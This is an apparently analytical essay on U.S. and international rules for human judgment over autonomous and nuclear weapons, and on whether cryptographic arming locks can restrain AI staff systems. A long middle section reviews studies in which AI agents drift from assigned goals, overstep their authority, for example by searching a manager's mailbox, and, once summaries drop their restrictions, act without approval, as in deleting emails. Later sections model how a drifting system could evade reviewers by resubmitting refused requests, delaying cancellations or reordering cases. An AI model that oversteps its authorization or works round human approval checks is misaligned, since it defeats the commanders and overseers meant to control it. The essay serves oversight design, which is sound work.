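The main American rule is a Pentagon directive that dates from 2012. Its current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A weapon can meet this requirement even if nobody exercises that judgment. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

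The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, said the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

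Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that defended the vagueness, arguing that the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The article gives an example of the difficulty. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Under the directive, an operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but a particular model of tank is too broad. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. If a code had armed the swarm at launch, the log would look the same whether or not the drones hunted individual tanks.

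The larger gap for AI in headquarters is that the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. The Maven Smart System recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so it is probably outside the rule. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. The strike on the school in Minab may therefore have met all of the directive's design requirements. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. It isn't clear that the strike fits this definition, because somebody did intend to hit the building, though presumably not the children in it.

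To close this gap, the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In April, however, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report on internal documents cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

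### A revision due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

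The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update should contain. It never mentions human judgment. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. By that definition, an AI system can't be part of the chain, even if it drafts every order. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for the use of AI, but only in a passage about censorship, surveillance and civil liberties that doesn't mention targets.

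According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, feared the update would be rushed. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by AI targeting recommendations. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

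The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing much of the 2023 directive into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's bill endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, but also specifies what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of "target selection data and logic" and a central file of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

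Press accounts differ on how much headquarters work the bill covers. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment, while NOTUS describes a ban on planning attacks without it. Only the ban NOTUS describes would clearly cover a system used by headquarters staff.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's text was still its committee's version. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

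### Nuclear promises

Governments have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Country | Statement |
|---|---|
| United States, law for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions |
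| United States, May 2026 | A human stays "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France, 2022, with Britain and the United States | "Human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |
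| China, 2024, with the United States | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use |

The American law covers the execution of a decision. Two missile officers who turn their keys have each taken a positive human action, and so has a crew member who enters the code for a permissive action link. Their actions would satisfy the law even if the president had relied on a mistaken AI summary of the warning data. The 2026 statement goes further because the word "informing" also covers the people and machines that tell the president an attack has begun.

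A log of codes can't show whether any of these countries is keeping its promise, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The evidence would have to come from equipment design, exercises and the handling of false alarms, which countries keep secret. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

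Russia has objected to using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them. The objection may be convenient, but it is reasonable, because a government can't produce evidence that it meets an undefined standard.

The United States and China discussed the subject again in November 2026, when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written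 statement from the talks. A rule in Bessent's words would also be easy to satisfy, because a general who only glanced at a summary would count as involved in the decision.

### What a log can show

The rules and bills use different terms, which call for different evidence. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that the committee partly adopted, would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) refers to "human command responsibility". Commanders can be responsible for a strike they never considered, so a list of duties and a log of credentials may be enough to show responsibility. Control is the ability to stop or redirect a weapon, which testers can measure by trying to do so. Judgment happens in a person's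 head, so records are only indirect evidence of it.

| Requirement | Records that would support it | What a log of valid codes adds |
|---|---|---|
| The design allows appropriate judgment | Design documents, tests with trained operators, both senior approvals | Almost nothing |
| The attack stays within the time and area the commander intended | The signed limits, the weapon's track and the point of impact | The limits themselves, if the signature covers them |
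| The force keeps target-selection data and logic | The target file as it stood, the software version, the recommendation and the evidence the reviewer opened | A link between an approval and one version of the file |
| A human acts to execute a nuclear order | Equipment that can't proceed without a person, and witnesses | The time at which someone or something used the credential |
| A human is in the loop when informing the president | Warning reports, with the names of those who compared them with sensor data | Nothing |

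Suppose the log for the radar strike reads "05:30:12, key 7, weapon 4471, accepted". The log would contain the same line whether the officer who holds key 7 studied the target for twenty minutes, approved it without looking, or was away while a program used the key.

Many log entries together are more useful than one, though mainly for showing that judgment was absent. Suppose one officer's key approves 1,000 strikes during a 12-hour shift. The officer could have given two minutes each to at most 360 of them, so at least 640 got less. Headquarters might answer that the officer had studied the files the day before. A record of when the officer opened each file would test that claim. But if auditors count minutes, busy officers will learn to leave files open on the screen.

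Results on planted errors, false orders that a headquarters could mix into a key holder's queue, are harder to fake. If a key holder approved 50 out of 50 planted orders, their true detection rate would very probably be below 6 percent. These results are evidence of the key holder's habits, but they can't establish what the key holder understood about a particular strike. The best record of that understanding is probably a sentence or two, written by the key holder before approving, that gives the reason for the strike and the evidence they looked at. It would be stored with a copy of what was on the screen. An officer who writes "radar, antenna visible in this morning's image" gives an investigator a claim to check. A staff system could write that sentence too, so the headquarters would have to stop it from offering one.

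Someone also has to be able to read the records. The directive requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, which means insiders. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon won't discuss its reviews of particular weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has better access through its watchdog agency, the GAO, which reported in October that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

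### Whether to build control into the machine

One camp wants the weapon itself to enforce human control. The Senate committee's requirements for manual control and termination fit this view, as does Oktenli's argument for a binding check outside the AI model. The best argument for this approach is that policies are easy to change. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius, a drone that can find and track targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. If that arrangement is only a setting, a commander under pressure could change it in an afternoon. Such a change would be harder to make quietly if each attack needed a code from a person's own key, because the force would have to modify the weapon or give the keys to software.

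NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. That rules out an arming lock whose manufacturer could refuse a code on its own authority. The armed forces would then control a lock meant to restrain them, and could reprogram it when it blocked something they wanted to do. An outside inspector might notice the change but couldn't prevent it.

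The Pentagon's public position, as an official told NOTUS, is that responsibility lies with "the human operator and the chain of command" and not with the software. This makes sense because the law of war imposes duties on people, and a court can punish an officer but not a program. A commander can also weigh circumstances that the designer of a lock did not foresee. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), another of the bills, likewise provides for accountable individuals for each weapon system that uses AI to generate or recommend targets.

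The official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive doesn't require this, since it permits weapons to select and attack targets with no further human input once the senior officials have approved the weapons.

People are also held responsible mostly after the fact, and only if someone investigates. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon hadn't released its findings. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, said Congress was responding to concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". There were probably many decision-makers at Minab, and the public doesn't know who they were.

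Others object to mandatory approvals because they cause delays. According to Small Wars Journal, the human-judgment rule has long caused friction between legal review and the speed of buying weapons. Delays in combat can be much more serious. Suppose a ship detects twenty missiles 24 kilometers away, each flying toward it at 300 meters a second. They arrive in 80 seconds, so an operator who had to approve each interception separately would have four seconds for each. Nobody could exercise much judgment in that time, and the delay might kill the crew. The directive already exempts such defenses from senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack objects, not people.

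The argument is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. The delay of a second look usually matters little there, and a mistake can do enormous harm. Gallego adds a military reason for care. An accident with a hastily approved weapon could lead an ally to close its bases to American forces, and an enemy who understood this might try to provoke such an accident.

The experiments support the complaint that approvals become a formality. Only 13.6 percent of professional testers refused a plainly dangerous command, so a rule that adds more approvals may add very little judgment. Approvals may still be useful if a headquarters reserves them for strikes where the evidence is old or civilians are near.

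### The lock as an alibi

A lock could make a weak approval look strong. After a bad strike, a spokesperson could truthfully announce that a human had authorized every weapon with a personal cryptographic key. Most listeners would take this to mean that a person had considered the target and decided to strike it, but the log would show only that the keys had been used.

The same confusion could arise long before a strike. A contractor could cite the lock as evidence that a weapon allows human judgment, and the directive's wording would give that argument some support. Reviewers would need tests with real operators to find out whether people exercise that judgment. The Senate bill would have such tests overseen by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang.

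A lock might also displace better safeguards. To save money, a headquarters could dismiss the people who compare old target files with new images and still report that every strike carries a valid authorization. Such cuts can happen without a lock, as when Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, but a lock would make them easier to defend.

Defenders of credential logs can reply that the logs were never meant to prove judgment. A signed approval shows investigators which key was used, when and, if the signature covers it, for which version of the target file. At Minab, such records would have shown whose approvals the coordinates had passed through and whether anyone had signed after the analyst's 2019 note. Investigators would still have had to ask those people what they knew. If an officer claimed that someone else had used their key, investigators would then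 examine who had access to it and why. Abadi had this kind of responsibility in mind when he wrote "A says s", where A is responsible for the statement whether or not A composed it.

A personal key may also make people more careful because they know their names will be on the order. This is plausible, especially since the Belgian cadets felt less responsible when they worked with an AI system. But a key holder who approves hundreds of orders a day may get used to having their name on them.

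The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but a log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. It clearly identifies the officer at the end of the chain but omits the superior who set a pace of 1,000 targets a day and the official who cut the review team, because neither of them needed a code. An armed force could correct this by requiring signatures on those decisions too. A commander who switched off the age limit on target files for the first day of a war would have to sign that order with a personal key. An investigator could then trace who had left a single reviewer with 43 seconds per target.

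## What the cases share, and how much a lock reduces drift

The person who enters a code has often had little to do with preparing the order. The table compares the cases on this point.

| Case | What the check verified | What it did not verify | Who prepared the order | What caught the error, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | The right code or pulse pattern | Whether the president's decision is sound | The president, with advisers | Nothing in the launch chain; a check near the president could |
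| The 1971 alert | The day's code word | Whether anyone meant to send the alert | A clerk with a ready-made tape | Other channels, such as the White House line |
| The Bybit theft | Three genuine signatures | Whether the signers had seen that order | Thieves, behind an altered web page | Nothing in time; a separate display or a list of permitted recipients could have |
| The Minab strike | A place on the approved target list (no code lock) | Whether the building was still military | Officers using old data; AI's part is unproven | Nothing in time; a current image could have |
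| Dangerous commands in a coding study | A tester's click on "approve" | Whether the tester had judged the command | Researchers, in an AI agent's name | 13.6 percent of testers, and more often an automatic check |
| Signed mission limits | That an action fits the limits | Whether the limits are right | An operator, sometimes with a language model | The gate, for actions outside the limits; only a person could add a missing limit |
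| Rules on human judgment | That someone or something used a credential | Whether its owner considered the order | Headquarters staff and their software | Planted false orders and written reasons could |

Most of these checks worked as designed. They compared an order with a code, a signature or a limit, but the order usually contained the mistake before it was checked. When someone caught a mistake, or could have, the evidence generally came from a source that the order's author didn't control.

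An order from a drifting AI staff system would pass the lock for the same reason. How much this matters depends partly on whether AI systems drift at all, which researchers have been testing since 2025.

### Agents under pressure

The first experiments put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave each agent a goal in its opening instructions, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then traded for 30 simulated quarters while reading emails from unhappy investors and news about more profitable rivals. None of these messages told it to change its goal. Drift was scored from 0, meaning the agent stuck to its goal as well as it did without pressure, to a maximum of 1.

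When the instructions named profit as the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Scores fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step toward lower emissions, then switch to the emissions goal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents drifted more by failing to sell their old holdings than by buying the wrong new ones. Because the best model did so well, Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare later models.

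In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then showed these models the full record of a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal for 30 quarters, and had them take it over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some other models identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the test. In the longest version, most models put each new budget into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

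The effect depended on the task. In an emergency-room simulation, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A low drift score shows that an agent followed its instructions, so it is a good result only if the instructions were good.

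A model can also drift toward values that its training favored. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks under one standing rule and placed comments in the code that argued against it. When the rule favored speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task, so a test that stopped after the first task would have missed the drift. It rarely broke the opposite rule.

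These agents were under pressure to drift. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would overstep their authority without that pressure, simply because it was useful. Each of its 648 tasks had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email had the contact record it needed but could also search a manager's mailbox. Models that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. The model that overstepped least, in 3 percent of runs, completed only 27 percent of the tasks.

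The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without any violation in 86 percent of the tasks. But the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task required, usually early on. An arming lock would not detect that, because the agent has not yet sent an arming request.

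*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) also provides good evidence that agents can stay on course. Its coding agents built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. Between 96 and 100 percent of their work served the task, including changes approved along the way, and this share did not decline toward the end.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

Agents can keep pursuing a goal after losing the restrictions that came with it. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the surrounding software periodically replaces the record with a summary, usually written by the model itself. Engineers call this compaction.

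Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at what the summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet, or deriving the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the software had instructed the model to keep any constraints that should persist.

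The researchers found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated in the first test, because they began cheating before the first summary.

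Prohibitions can weaken even without a summary. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over a long conversation, models keep doing what a rule requires but gradually start doing what a rule forbids. The paper attributes this mainly to the growing amount of later text, which competes with the original rule for the model's attention.

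In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how agents behave after a summary replaces the record. Seven models each had to follow rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. None broke a rule while the rules were in view, but after one summary the models broke them in 30 percent of runs. They broke rules specific to an organization most often, but still mostly refused actions that their training had taught them to refuse, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

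Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries. When the summary came from GLM-5.1, the violation rate was between 7 and 13 percent, whichever model was acting. When it came from DeepSeek or Claude, the rate ranged from 33 to 93 percent, and GLM broke the rule in 53 percent of runs using DeepSeek's summary. Violations fell to zero when the software copied the rule back in word for word after every summary.

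An example in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) comes closest to an arming decision. A user told an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The agent complied until a summary dropped that restriction and described the task as deleting promotional emails. When the user asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

### From trading funds to a headquarters

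These numbers can't be used to estimate a drift rate for a military staff system. None of the experiments involved targets, and the models tested are older than the strongest current ones. The trading simulation gave agents two conflicting goals, so the researchers could measure drift by adding up investments. A headquarters has many goals at once and no comparable way to measure drift.

The conditions that caused trouble would nevertheless be common in staff work. A planning system may run for weeks and summarize its working record many times. A new model may take over the files of an older one, as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues. Much of a commander's guidance is local and negative, such as an instruction not to strike power lines in one province this month. Summaries lost this kind of rule most often, so the instruction could be lost if it exists only in the system's working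 record.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and applies them to imagined military cases. In one case, a system keeps the battlefield picture up to date as officers change shifts. It passes on its own inferences along with observations, without marking which is which. Its behavior may change as these inferences build up, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has installed new software.

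They also point out that useful adaptation and drift can look the same from outside. A system may move a target up the list because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread what the commander wants, and the commander sees the same new list either way. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need the reasons and evidence behind the change and a clear record of what the commander had asked for.

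The unsold stocks suggest that a staff system might nominate sensible new targets but fail to remove old ones that no longer belong on the list. Human organizations already make this mistake, as the outdated record at Minab shows. An arming lock checks requests to act, so it can't detect that somebody should have deleted an entry months earlier.

If a capable staff system drifts, the evidence suggests it will probably keep pursuing the objective it was given, but with a restriction missing, rather than suddenly change its goal. A key holder would find this hard to spot, because the resulting request still looks like competent help with the commander's plan.

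### Drafting and requesting

As long as an AI system doesn't have the key, it can't arm a locked weapon by itself. This protection works whatever the reason for the attempt. The agent that deleted ten emails could do so because the mail program accepted its command. A weapon that needed a code from a person would have stayed unarmed, even though the agent had lost the instruction to wait.

The key has to be somewhere the agent cannot access, though. In tests by Cao and colleagues, agents searched mailboxes that they could open but had no authority to use. If an officer stored codes in a shared folder or received them by email, an agent looking for background could find them. Keeping the key in a separate device therefore matters more than telling the staff system not to use it.

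When a system only drafts orders, a human can refuse each one, but if the human approves a drifted draft, it will arm the weapon like any other. Chen's remedy suggests that headquarters could make refusal more likely by keeping standing restrictions in a signed file and displaying them beside every draft. Reviewers then wouldn't depend on the staff system to repeat the restrictions.

If the system also requests codes, it can try again after a refusal. Assume that a key holder refuses a drifted request 70 percent of the time, and that the system may submit each one three times with different wording. If each decision is independent of the last, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

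> 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

So about 13 of 20 drifted requests would get through, compared with 6 if each were tried only once. A key holder who remembered the earlier refusals would stop more of them, but might not remember after dozens of requests or on a different shift.

Nuclear code locks limit the number of wrong guesses, and a headquarters could similarly limit refused requests. After one refusal, the target would stay blocked until a person reviewed the file and recorded what had changed. The software would have to identify the target by its location, because an AI system could otherwise resubmit the same building under a new name.

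### Relaying and holding the key

An AI system that relays messages can't forge a signed order, but it can withhold, delay or reorder what it carries. Suppose headquarters sends an order at 0500 and cancels it at 0510. If the relay delivers the order at once but the cancellation at 0540, it has changed the outcome without forging anything.

Numbering the messages helps only partly, because a crew that has received message 8 can't tell whether message 9 exists. In a stricter design, headquarters would sign a new permission every ten minutes, and the weapon would disarm if one didn't arrive. A relay that withheld a cancellation could then delay its effect by at most ten minutes. But the relay could block any strike by withholding the permissions, and the crew might think the radio link had failed.

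A relay could drift even if it delivered every message. If its designers rewarded it for quick approvals, it might learn to send easy cases first and leave difficult ones for the end of a shift, when the key holder is tired. Errors can also seem more authoritative as one agent passes them to the next, according to research that Richard and colleagues cite. A signature protects the order, but usually not the comments that accompany it.

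If the AI system holds the key, the lock works only against outsiders. If 20 of the system's orders drift, the lock will accept all 20.

People could replace the key, but they would first have to discover the drift and then reach every weapon that accepts the old key. In the meantime, the lock could still enforce a daily maximum or a list of forbidden areas if a different headquarters had signed that limit.

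### Two reviewers and one summary

Much depends on the people who review the requests. In a hypothetical case, a staff system makes 1,000 requests, and 20 of them have drifted from what the commander wants. All 1,000 receive valid codes if the reviewers approve them, so the lock by itself stops none of the 20.

A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the 20 drifted requests misses 6. If a second reviewer is just as good and the two reviewers' misses are independent, both miss the same request with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which leaves 1.8 requests on average.

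The two reviewers probably aren't independent if they read the same AI-written summary. If the summary omits that a substation also supplies a town, neither reviewer sees that reason to refuse. This is a common-cause failure, and it can cancel the benefit of having a second reviewer. The nuclear industry led the study of such failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modeling them to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

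Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. The factor β is the share of an item's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other items. If each reviewer misses a drifted request with probability q, the model splits q into two parts:

- βq is the probability of a miss from the common cause, which affects both reviewers at once.
- (1 − β)q is the probability of a miss that is the reviewer's own, so both reviewers have to make one separately.

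With D drifted requests, the number that passes both reviewers is approximately

> D × [βq + ((1 − β)q)²]

Here D is 20 and q is 0.3. If half of each reviewer's misses come from the summary, β is 0.5 and the result is 20 × (0.15 + 0.15²) = 3.45, or about 3.5. If all the misses come from the summary, β is 1 and 6 remain, the same as with one reviewer.

| Reviewers | Share of misses with a common cause | Drifted requests left of 20 |
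|---|---|---|
| One | Not applicable | 6 |
| Two | None | 1.8 |
| Two | One-tenth | 2.1 |
| Two | Half | 3.5 |
| Two | All | 6 |
| Three | Half | 3.1 |

Adding a third reviewer who reads the same summary barely helps. With β at one-half, even a hundred reviewers would let 3 drifted requests through, because the common cause alone accounts for that many misses. Giving the second reviewer the original images and reports would help more. If that reduced β to one-tenth, two reviewers would catch more drifted requests than three with β at one-half.

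Nobody has measured β for officers who review strike orders. Chen's experiment gives some reason to expect a high value where reviewers depend on one summary, since replacing the summary often changed the violation rate more than replacing the model that acted on it. But the experiment tested AI agents following a rule, not people looking for mistakes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in digital control systems, where one fault can make several components fail together. A headquarters could estimate its own β by planting false orders and counting how often both reviewers miss the same one.

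The assumed catch rate of 70 percent is also generous. At the 13.6 percent that testers achieved in the coding study, one reviewer would miss about 17 of the 20 drifted requests, and two independent reviewers would together miss about 15. Automation bias could push commanders' catch rate toward that level, while better evidence and a lighter workload could raise it.

### Fewer codes and shorter permissions

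A lock can reduce the harm from drift even when no reviewer recognizes a drifted request. If a headquarters issues only 50 codes a day, a staff system that makes 1,000 requests a day can't cause more than 50 strikes. If 2 percent of the requests have drifted and staff choose among them without noticing which ones, there will be about one drifted strike a day, compared with 20 if every request received a code.

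A daily limit on codes also gives people time to discover the drift. If reviews after the strikes reveal it on the third day, a headquarters without a limit will have carried out about 60 drifted strikes, while one limited to 50 codes a day will have carried out about 3. A single reviewer working 12 hours could spend more than 14 minutes on each of 50 orders, compared with 43 seconds on each of 1,000.

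The result is worse if the staff system also ranks the requests. It may put its drifted choices first, and all 20 could then be among the 50 that receive codes that day. People therefore need some say in the ranking. The limit may also hold back urgent, correct requests among the 950 without codes, so a force might exempt defense against incoming missiles.

Expiring codes help in a similar way. If the authority for a series of strikes ends at midnight, somebody has to renew it for them to continue, so a commander who becomes uneasy can stop the strikes by doing nothing. Without an expiry time, the same commander would have to find and cancel every outstanding order. Refusal is even simpler, because a key holder who has a doubt can leave the weapon locked without proving that the staff system is wrong.

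An auditor can use logs to find drift that no single order shows. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 approved targets used to be electrical substations, and the number rises to 40. At the old rate, the count would usually vary by chance between about 11 and 29, so the auditor would have good reason to investigate. The auditor would then need to find out whether the commander had asked for more substations, because a deliberate change of strategy would produce the same count. This check would only be possible if the log recorded the type of target as well as the weapon's number.

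### Codes issued in advance

A lock helps most when codes are scarce and a person releases each one. Operational pressure works against both conditions, because a commander who expects a busy night, or fears losing contact with a ship, may want codes available beforehand. This practice has many precedents. By Bruce Blair's account, Minuteman crews had the eight zeros in their launch checklist, and the tape for the 1971 alert already contained the day's code word.

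Issuing codes early can be sensible for a crew that may lose contact or has only seconds to fire. But a code that is already available locally shows only that somebody expected to need it. The target or the reason for striking it may have changed since the code was issued.

Issuing codes in advance can also change an AI staff system's role without anyone announcing a new policy. If officers load 200 codes into the system at dusk so that it can respond quickly, it becomes a key holder for 200 strikes. An official could still say that a human had issued every code. The daily limit and the expiry time would still apply, but nobody would have a chance to refuse a particular target.

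The lock may also make reviewers less careful, as other reliable systems do. There is no direct evidence of how large this effect would be. In the illustrative calculation, if confidence in the lock reduced one reviewer's catch rate from 70 to 60 percent, 8 drifted requests would pass instead of 6.

The lock's value against drift therefore depends on how a force uses it. If the lock reduces 1,000 strikes to 50 and gives reviewers the original evidence, it can prevent far more harm than a small loss of attention would cause. If it only adds a code to all 1,000 and leads the headquarters to dismiss its reviewers, the force will be better protected against thieves but more exposed to drift in its own staff system.

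A practical safeguard is to make advance codes narrower than ordinary ones. With a signed scope, each code could cover one named target for a few hours and stop working if the evidence behind it changes. A force could also require a second headquarters to approve any batch and count the unused codes when the batch expires. If officers regularly asked for 200 codes and used 30, the second headquarters would have reason to issue fewer the next night.
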